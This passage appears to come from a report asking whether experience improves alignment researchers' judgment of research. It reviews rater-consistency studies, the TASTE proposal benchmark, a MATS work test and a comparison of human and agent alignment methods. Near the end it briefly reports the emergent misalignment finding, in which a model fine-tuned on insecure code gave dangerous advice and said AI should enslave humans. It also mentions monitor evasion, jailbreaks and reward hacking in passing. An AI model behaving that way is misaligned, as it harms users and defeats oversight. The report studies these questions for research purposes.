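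Treating the most senior person's verdicts as correct biases the estimates of everyone else's error rates. Walter and Irwig make this point about the temptation to assume that a senior clinician is always right, at least compared with students. If Ruth and Tomas are each right 80 per cent of the time and the funder marks Tomas against Ruth's answers, he will score 68 per cent. Frank might score higher than Tomas despite having worse judgment if he had learned from Ruth. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this effect when AI models served as answer keys. Each model inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

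### Consistency and discrimination

The funder can compare a judge's scores with her own other scores instead of with other judges' scores. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an index for this in 2003. A good judge should give different scores to different items (discrimination) and similar scores to the same item on different occasions (consistency). The index divides the variation between items by the variation between repeated scores for the same item.

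Suppose Ruth and Tomas each score three proposals out of ten, and score them again a month later.

| | Ruth | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 8, then 9 | 7, then 4 |
| Evasion study | 5, then 5 | 5, then 6 |
| New benchmark | 2, then 3 | 3, then 5 |

Ruth's index is about 55 and Tomas's is about 0.6. Tomas's scores vary more between his two attempts than between proposals, so the funder should give them little weight.

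In tests with known answers, the index worked moderately well. Students with higher indexes were better at mental arithmetic (rank correlation of about 0.5), and golfers with higher indexes putted closer to the target (about 0.7).

A poor judge can pass by being consistently wrong. Someone who ranked proposals by length would produce the same ranking every time and earn an excellent score. Ruth might do nearly as well by always preferring evasion studies. She might also remember what she wrote a month ago, since a research proposal is easier to recognise than an X-ray.

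Failing a consistency test is more informative than passing one. If a judge sees the same pairs twice and reverses her choice on 30 per cent of them, one of her two answers on each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 15 per cent of all her answers are wrong. A judge who never reverses her choice could still be wrong on any number of pairs.

The index is hard to interpret when it shows no effect of experience. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. In the first of their two studies, flight experience was unrelated to the index, and the three groups didn't differ significantly. Experience may not have improved the pilots' judgment of weather, or it may have improved something the index can't measure, and telling which would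 require an answer key.

### Coherence

A funder can also test whether a judge changes her mind for reasons that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which she reads two proposals. Philosophers are a good group to test because, like people who argue about future AI systems, they train in spotting bad reasoning but seldom learn whether their conclusions were right.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that the order in which moral puzzles were presented swayed professional philosophers about as much as it swayed other people. Critics suggested that true experts would do better, or that the philosophers had answered too quickly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested both possibilities in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), which studied 497 people with graduate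 degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

Participants judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In one, somebody diverts it onto a track where it kills one person. In the other, somebody pushes or drops a person into its path. People were more likely to call the two acts morally equal if they read about the pushing or dropping first. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 56 per cent rated them equal in that order and 26 per cent in the reverse order. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 52 and 42 per cent. The specialists therefore seemed to do worse, though only 99 of them gave usable answers and the difference between the groups could be chance.

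Another puzzle offered a choice between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everybody. When the wording described how many people would be saved, 32 per cent of the philosophers chose the gamble. When it described the same outcomes as deaths, 79 per cent did. For the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

Half of the participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest but were swayed just as much. Philosophers who said they were experts on these puzzles, or who had held a stable opinion beforehand, did no better. The study was large enough to detect fairly small differences between philosophers and other academics, but less able to detect differences among philosophers.

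These shifts may not all be mistakes. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts who know the puzzle should be less prone to this reading, and that it doesn't explain why seeing the other wording first changed people's answers. People can also learn something from one case that is relevant to the next, but philosophers who already knew both cases had little to learn this way.

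The funder could run the same kind of test by telling some reviewers that a detector catches 90 per cent of planted lies and telling others that it misses 10 per cent. If the wording changed senior reviewers' scores as much as juniors', seniority would not have protected them from this kind of error.

A coherence test can favour a stubborn judge over a careful one who is torn, because extreme and simple views tend to be stable. Someone who believed that detectors never work would reject the proposal under either description, and someone who always chose the gamble would be perfectly coherent in the philosophers' study.

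### Seed questions

The engineer and mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts' answers by how well they answer questions that can be checked. Before asking experts what a client wants to know, the organisers ask them ten or so of these "seed questions", which are about quantities from the same field whose true values the organisers know or soon will.

Hanea and Nane (2021) describe the usual format in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. For each quantity, the expert gives a best estimate, a low value with a 5 per cent chance that the truth is below it, and a high value with a 5 per cent chance that the truth is above it. The method scores how well the experts' ranges match the truth and how narrow they are.

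A good expert's ranges should contain the truth on about nine questions in ten. Such an expert would have only about a one in 600 chance of missing five or more out of ten, so Cooke's method would give very little weight to someone who missed five.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 such studies on subjects including volcanoes, sea level and food prices after Brexit. Only 133 of the 516 experts passed the usual 5 per cent test of statistical accuracy. The others' ranges fitted the true values too badly for chance to be a likely explanation. Most panels had at least one expert who passed.

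The differences between the experts were mostly real. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among each panel's members a thousand times to see what the scores would look like if the experts didn't differ in skill. The real panel's average accuracy score beat 95 per cent of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, when luck alone would produce two or three. The researchers also set the experts' weights using four fifths of the seed questions and tested those weights on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies.

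That is strong evidence that a short test can find better judges within a professional panel, where DellaVigna and Pope's single test question failed. But the final test was also made of seed questions. Hanea and Nane say the method assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will do well on the real ones, and that there is no reason to expect skill at one type of task to carry over to another. They cite two studies in which people who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

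The best seeds are forecasts in the same field that come true soon after the session. A funder could ask Ruth and Tomas what share of planted lies a detector will catch in ten experiments that other teams are about to finish. A specialist who follows every new result on detectors would probably do very well. The same person could be completely wrong about whether detectors will matter once models can evade them. Seeds can therefore qualify someone to predict experiments, but not to rank agendas by importance, because nobody has any seeds for that. (An expert could also make sure of capturing the truth by giving absurdly wide ranges, which is why the method also rewards narrow ones.)

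### Later outcomes

Later outcomes may provide the answers. The funder could record which proposals Ruth and Tomas preferred, wait two years and see how those proposals turned out.

Waiting for results helps most when someone has carried out the work. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a benchmark built from points in long tasks where an AI agent could have taken either of two directions. The model being tested picks one, and the recorded result of the task determines which was better. The paper also cites evidence that judgments of ideas often flip once someone has carried them out, so many labels would have been wrong if they had relied only on opinions of the plans.

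Studies usually measure judgment about whole research directions against what other researchers did next. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the problems and methods that AI agents choose with those that people chose in papers published afterwards. According to the paper, a close match shows that the agents anticipated a community's choices, but not that those choices were good. A proposal that matches nothing might be a valuable direction that everyone neglected.

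A poor judge can pass this test by following trends. Someone who always picked the topic with the largest number of recent papers would predict the next year's papers fairly well. Senior people have a further advantage, because the projects they favour tend to attract the money and staff that produce papers.

A poor judge can also pass by luck, since few outcomes are known within two years. Combining the tests makes sense because different poor judges fail different ones. A stubborn but perfectly coherent judge has no special advantage on seed questions, and a judge who follows fashion may change her ranking when asked again a year later.

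### How many judgments a study needs

Even with a good measure, most studies of alignment researchers would be too small to show whether seniority matters. Suppose senior researchers are right 70 per cent of the time and juniors 60 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, the number of judgments needed from each group is about

7.85 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² = 353

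The 7.85 comes from the chosen levels of significance and power. The number required grows with the randomness of each answer and shrinks with the square of the gap, so halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number required.

The 353 judgments have to be independent. If 35 seniors from one school each judged the same ten pairs, the study would have 350 judgments. But if their errors had a correlation of 0.2, the 35 seniors would be equivalent to only about 4.5 independent judges on each pair, which gives about 45 independent judgments in all.

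A study could instead give every rater a score and correlate the scores with years of experience. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 raters, roughly one in seven of the 600 technical researchers in the 2025 headcount.

That figure assumes that the study knows each rater's accuracy exactly. Suppose raters' true accuracies average 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each person judges twenty items. Luck alone gives a person's score a standard deviation of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20), or 10.7 points, twice as large as the real differences between people. The correlation that the study sees is

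true correlation × √(5² / (5² + 10.7²)) = true correlation × 0.42

If each rater judged twenty items, a true correlation of 0.5 between experience and accuracy would appear as about 0.2. Detecting it would take about 170 raters, compared with 29 under perfect measurement. If the true correlation were 0.3, the study would need about 480 raters, which is most of the technical field.

The editors in Gong and colleagues' study rated only eight pitches each. If their true accuracies also varied by five points, a true correlation of 0.5 between career stage and accuracy would have shown up as about 0.14. A study of 48 people can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.4 or more, so the finding that accuracy was unrelated to career stage is compatible with a strong relationship.

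Researchers can correct for the shrinkage by dividing the observed correlation by 0.42, but this widens the uncertainty in the same proportion. Giving each person more items is better. With about 390 each, the true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.45. Few senior researchers would judge 390 proposals for a study, though they might answer 390 short questions about experimental results.

### The people who stayed

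Senior researchers are the people who entered the field some years ago and didn't leave. As with the Canadian intelligence analysts, this selection can produce a gap in judgment between seniors and juniors even if nobody's judgment improves with experience.

Suppose 100 people join. Half are right 70 per cent of the time and half 60 per cent, for an average of 65 per cent. Over five years, 80 per cent of the better judges stay but only 40 per cent of the weaker ones. The 60 who remain average 66.7 per cent, almost two percentage points better than new entrants, and this gap might be mistaken for an effect of experience.

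The better judges may instead be more likely to leave. If AI companies hire them for other work, so that 40 per cent of the better judges and 80 per cent of the weaker ones remain, the seniors will average 63.3 per cent. If five years of experience had improved everyone by two points, the seniors would average 65.3, and experience would appear to have done almost nothing.

The difference between learning and selection matters most to Tomas, who wants to know whether three years in the field will make him a better judge.

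Selection can also mislead the funder if employers keep people for the wrong reason. With few outcomes to go by, a manager may tend to keep researchers whose opinions seem sensible because they are close to the manager's own. After five years, the remaining seniors would agree with each other more than the newcomers do, and the three-judge method would count that agreement as accuracy.

The choice of whom to compare can also distort the result, as it did at ICML, where the students had passed a test that the other reviewers hadn't taken.

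To separate learning from selection, a study would have to test people when they join the field and again years later, including those who have since left, on new questions of the same difficulty. Someone like Tomas would be tested now and again in two and a half years, whether or not he still worked in alignment.

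## Evidence from alignment research itself

Alignment researchers have begun to test their own judgment. The most direct test, TASTE, is close to the funder's problem. People with between six months and four years in AI safety, a range that includes both Ruth and Tomas, scored short research proposals.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues started from 93 real proposals by full-time researchers at Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. An AI model guessed what question each proposal might have been answering, and a model then wrote new proposals for those questions. After several rounds of selection, 135 proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions. One proposal was to test whether a model gets better at evading its monitors after seeing records of its own monitoring.

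The ten raters came from Constellation, a research centre, and MATS, a fellowship that places new researchers with mentors. Four of them read each set of three proposals, scored each proposal from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair who had rated the same proposals. Those two hadn't taken part in the researcher's discussion, so any agreement with the researcher couldn't have come from one partner persuading the other.

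| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only among the strongly confident judgments, from 59 to 68 per cent. With 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after, that difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be luck.

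Some evidence suggests that discussion did help. When Baig and colleagues averaged the two partners' first scores, agreement with the other pair was 57 per cent, compared with 68 per cent after discussion. Discussion also lets people correct misreadings, which averaging can't do. But this comparison is just as small.

### What the filter does

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, reducing the set to 92. The researcher's preference in each pair became the gold label, the answer the benchmark treats as correct.

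On these pairs, other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. Many pairs combined proposals from different questions, which often had no other rater in common, so Baig and colleagues took one person's score for the first proposal and another's for the second. A stricter comparison, using only people who had scored both proposals, gave 83 per cent but covered only 50 of the 92 pairs.

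Agreement between researchers can rise from 53 to 77 per cent without anyone's judgment improving. Suppose 10 pairs in every 100 are clear, and each researcher is right on 90 per cent of those and guesses on the other 90. Two researchers will agree on 82 per cent of the clear pairs and half of the rest, or about 53 per cent overall. If they are confident only about the clear pairs, keeping only the pairs they are confident about raises agreement to 82 per cent, but each researcher is still right on only 54 of the original 100.

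So the 77 per cent figure applies to pairs on which someone felt sure and saw a large difference. Strongly confident judgments made up only about a fifth of the comparisons after discussion. The filter would probably have discarded a pair like the detector and evasion proposals, because there are good arguments for both.

The estimate is also probably a little high, because Baig and colleagues chose the filter partly by checking which conditions gave the most agreement, and then measured agreement on the same ratings. The result also depends on which pairs they removed to meet the cap. When they removed pairs at random instead, agreement ranged from 70 to 82 per cent.

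Baig and colleagues call the 77 per cent the accuracy of experienced researchers, but it measures agreement with another researcher's opinion. If the labellers and the checkers were equally accurate and made independent errors, 77 per cent agreement would mean that each was right about 87 per cent of the time. A perfect judge would then score only about 87 per cent on TASTE, because about 13 per cent of the labels would be wrong. If the researchers shared errors, more of the labels could be wrong.

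### Whose opinions became the answers

One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 gold labels, another supplied 27, and four of the ten supplied none. Only strongly confident judgments could become labels, so a careful researcher who seldom felt sure had little influence on the benchmark.

In most of the confidence studies described earlier, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. But in TASTE, strongly confident researchers agreed with outsiders more often. They may have been right more often, or they may have felt sure about the kinds of proposal that most people in their circle like.

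The scale also has seniority built into it.

| Score | What the score means | Times given |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A mentor's idea, at the level of a full-time experienced alignment researcher | 20 |
| 4 | A research fellow's idea on a good day | 130 |
| 3 | A typical research fellow's idea | 397 |
| 2 | Surprisingly good for a language model, but weak for a person | 379 |
| 1 | A typical language model's idea | 145 |

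The scale assumes that mentors have better ideas than fellows, which is close to what a study of seniority would test. Raters were also told to give preferences that "an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with", so a rater who followed the instructions would try to predict senior opinion. The selection of proposals favoured those most similar to what researchers at the three organisations had already written, which made a good direction that all three had overlooked less likely to be included.

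In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to choose between reworded proposals by those full-time researchers and proposals by the AI system. The human proposals won about half the time, but they should have won most of the time if senior people write better proposals and researchers can tell. The raters also agreed with each other only about half the time, so they may not have been able to tell good proposals from bad ones. The experiment had no discussion stage, and Baig and colleagues think the raters needed more time.

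### Did the longer-serving raters do better?

Baig and colleagues identify the raters only by number and report no comparison by experience. Their figures for individual researchers suggest that such a comparison would have been uninformative.

Before discussion, the ten researchers' rates of agreement with people outside their pair ranged from 45 to 61 per cent. Each rate is based on only 12 to 53 comparisons, so if all ten had the same true rate of about 50 per cent, chance alone would give their measured rates a standard deviation of about 9 points. The actual standard deviation was about 7, so the results don't distinguish any rater from the others, by experience or by anything else. With only ten people, a correlation between experience and agreement would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

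Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, since people can agree with their colleagues just because they know what those colleagues think.

### Which disagreements would experience remove?

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The last column of this table is my own assessment.

| Cause | Share | Would experience reduce it? |
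|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Partly |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Probably not |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | A little |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% | Yes |
| Confusing text | 6% | No |
| Doubt about how far the proposal should answer the question | 5% | No |
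| Other reasons | 19% | Unclear |

Experience should help most with earlier work. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, leave detectable traces. She thought it was a sensible first step and hadn't seen any relevant papers. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and cited research suggesting that jailbroken models sometimes lie. Neither changed their ranking much. Knowing the literature gave the partner a relevant fact, but they still disagreed about how much novelty matters. (The first researcher is also the one who supplied 38 of the gold labels.)

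Differences in expectations are harder to classify. Some concern today's models, such as whether a detector trained on one kind of lie will catch another. People can learn about those from experiments, so Ruth should have an advantage over Tomas. Others concern the behavior of future systems, which neither Ruth nor Tomas has seen.

Different weights may not be errors at all, so more years in the field might change them without making them more correct.

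Researchers agreed on 53 per cent of comparisons before discussion. If everyone had known the earlier work, and this had settled every disagreement caused by not knowing it, agreement would have risen to about 57 per cent. If experience had also given everyone the same expectations, it would have reached about 68 per cent. Better reading and clearer text alone would have raised it to about 64 per cent. These estimates are generous, because people who clear up one disagreement often find another. They suggest that half an hour of careful reading may raise agreement as much as several years in the field.

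The gold labels may also favour novelty. Baig and colleagues asked five AI models to compare the proposals in each pair on novelty, tractability and importance. Researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models judged more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) and less tractable. The models' judgments of importance were only weakly related to the labels. Recognising a new idea requires knowing the old ones, so experience ought to help people match these labels, although a project can also be new because nobody thought it worth doing.

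### Why newer AI models may score worse

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test AI models. Claude Fable 5 did best, matching 60 per cent of the labels, and the worst model matched about 41 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both newer than Fable 5, scored near chance, although they were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

One interpretation is that research taste doesn't come with general ability. These models know far more than any researcher, so what they lack might be something people learn by working in the field. That would favor Ruth, and perhaps Tomas after six months.

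The labels also measure the preferences of only a few people, two of whom supplied 71 per cent of the labels. A better judge wouldn't necessarily agree with those people more often. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of earlier ratings, the models often based their predictions on which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. This can improve a model's score without improving its judgment.

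Chance is a third possibility. About 95 per cent of the time, random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 per cent, and the true range is wider because the pairs share proposals. We can therefore learn little from a score slightly below 50 per cent. A score far below 50 per cent would mean that the model could distinguish the better proposals from the worse ones but ranked them the wrong way round, since random guessing would get about half right.

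Fable 5 may have done this on part of the benchmark. Baig and colleagues report that it was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs from different questions. Its overall score of 60 per cent implies it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs from the same question. The raters and the models had the same instructions to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still took it into account. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models did 17 points better on the same-question pairs.

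A senior researcher could get a low score in the same way. If Ruth gave much more weight to importance than the two main labellers did, she would fail many of the pairs where importance and novelty conflict, whether or not her priorities were right.

The comparison between models and people is also uneven. The people who supplied the labels had discussed the proposals first, and the benchmark includes only the judgments they were sure of. The models had to answer every pair on their own.

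### Agreement about arguments

Researchers seem to agree more when they rate arguments than when they rate proposals. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of positions in AI safety, ethics, decision theory and other subjects where nobody can look up the right answer. They rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target was to the position and how well it attacked that target.

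In one example, an argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what she believes. Another critique is that the second premise contains the hidden moral claim, and the same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

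To measure agreement, six people independently rated up to 52 critiques, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. On a weighted measure that combines the different scores, their first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their final ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. Only three large disagreements remained. Raters who held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true still agreed closely on how strong the critique was.

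This result is encouraging for the funder because Ruth and Tomas might agree that one argument for detectors is weak, even if they never agree on whether detectors matter.

These figures are not directly comparable with TASTE's. Many of the critiques were obviously bad, which makes agreement easy. The raters spent hours discussing them, and the final average includes each rater's own scores. The raters also worked on the same project and may share philosophical training, so they could be making the same mistakes.

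Cooper and colleagues found that the most common causes of large early disagreements were different readings of the text and different standards for how much detail a critique needs. More years in the field would probably do little about either, but rechecking helped. Emery Cooper, who rated almost the whole dataset, rechecked her ratings before seeing other people's. This cut their distance from the final average by more than a third, from 0.123 to 0.077. She had AI models' ratings to compare with her own, but felt that most of the benefit came from rechecking.

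Her views influenced the final average, so part of this gain may come from her becoming more consistent with herself. Still, a funder could ask Ruth and Tomas to rate the same proposals again a week later, which would cost much less than finding someone with ten years of experience.

### A test of taste for newcomers

MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test for applicants to the fellowship's summer 2026 cohort. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places. Some mentors asked applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction, and 393 did. MATS then checked whether mentors were more likely to include higher-scoring applicants on their ranked lists.

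MATS summarised the result with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher test score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they didn't, with ties counting as half. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The research-taste test had an AUC of 0.63, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.69.

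MATS also had a composite score for each applicant. AI models graded research skills, technical ability and soft skills from the application, with more credit for experience close to the mentor's subject. The score's AUC among the same applicants was 0.62, so a single exercise predicted mentors' choices about as well as a detailed assessment of the person's background did.

The two scores were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.03), so using both should work better than using either alone. If they are independent among both ranked and unranked applicants, and roughly normally distributed, I estimate a combined AUC of about 0.68.

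Of the applicants in the test's top category, 47 per cent made it onto mentors' lists, compared with 12 per cent of those in the "below expectations" category. Twenty-four people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored as highly on average as the top category, but mentors ranked only three of them.

This last result suggests that mentors could see the test results, or at least the flags. If so, some of the 0.63 may reflect mentors using the score to decide whom to rank, which would make the test look more predictive than it is. Mentors may also have chosen for technical skill or shared interests as much as for taste.

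The test treats the mentors' opinions as correct, so it can't measure whether mentors judge research better than applicants do. An applicant with better taste than the mentors might have scored badly. Gong and colleagues' test of management researchers has a similar limitation because it treats journal tiers as correct, although journal tiers reflect the opinions of many more people.

### Twenty-eight researchers and a measurable task

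Experiments can score alignment researchers' ideas without relying on anyone's opinion. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, compared ideas from AI agents and from people for reducing failures that benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each idea was a training method meant to reduce one failure in a small model without making it worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

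Each method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that it closed. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 50 per cent of the gap on one and 8 per cent on the other would score √(0.5 × 0.08), or 20 per cent. A method that closed 90 per cent on the first and nothing on the second would score zero. This prevents a method from succeeding by fitting a single test.

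The human contestants were 28 researchers with at least one year of experience in technical AI safety and 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

The researchers' ideas often didn't work. On three of the seven alignment failures, none of their ideas scored above zero after the check on the model's other abilities. The best of their seven ideas for resisting jailbreaks closed 10 per cent of the gap, while the agents' best method closed 67 per cent. For sycophancy, the figures were 12 and 26 per cent. Evidently, people with a relevant paper and years of experience can't reliably tell in advance which of their own methods will work.

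The study's conditions weaken that conclusion somewhat. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas as they normally would, so a sound idea could score zero because of one wrong setting. Chen and colleagues also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources.

The agents won on all seven failures, but they also had many more attempts, which weakens this as evidence about the quality of their ideas. Against prompt injection, for example, they tried 151 methods, while people submitted three ideas. If agents' and people's ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, the best of the 154 would still come from the agents 98 per cent of the time. Under the same assumptions, the agents would have about a 77 per cent chance of winning on all seven failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison.

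Another experiment tested whether an experienced researcher's sense of direction helps. In 30 runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas, and in 30 others they chose their own starting point. The two sets had similar final scores. However, the agents could drop the human idea if something else worked better, and both groups had read the same human-written literature. When a team gets a score after every half-hour of training, a poor first choice wastes little time, so good taste at the start matters less. It would matter much more to a funder who can pay for only one project and won't see the result for two years.

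The paper's main results don't compare the 28 researchers by years of experience. Such a comparison probably wouldn't have found a significant correlation. With 28 people, a correlation has to be about 0.37 to be significant, and most of the ideas were for different failures. Everyone who worked on reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, got zero, so their scores can't distinguish more experienced researchers from less experienced ones. The fairest comparison is among people who worked on the same failure, but no failure had more than seven ideas.

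### A result that experts didn't expect

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write computer code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. For example, it gave dangerous advice and said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A survey of experts before publication found that the result was highly unexpected.

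Alignment researchers had used ordinary fine-tuning, the method here, for years and had worried about the outcome for longer. Their experience may still not have helped them predict it, because in most of the earlier cases they had learned from, narrow training had narrow effects.

It would be unfair to judge the field's forecasting by this case alone. People remember the emergent misalignment result because it was surprising, and nobody surveys experts about the many experiments that turned out as expected. Any famous surprise will make forecasters look bad, just as Tetlock's exclusion of easy questions made his experts look worse than they were.

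A single surprise is also weak evidence of who forecasts better. If 10 per cent of senior researchers and 5 per cent of juniors had predicted it, seniors would have been twice as likely to be right. But a survey would need about 430 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, and the two groups together would be larger than the whole technical field was in 2025.
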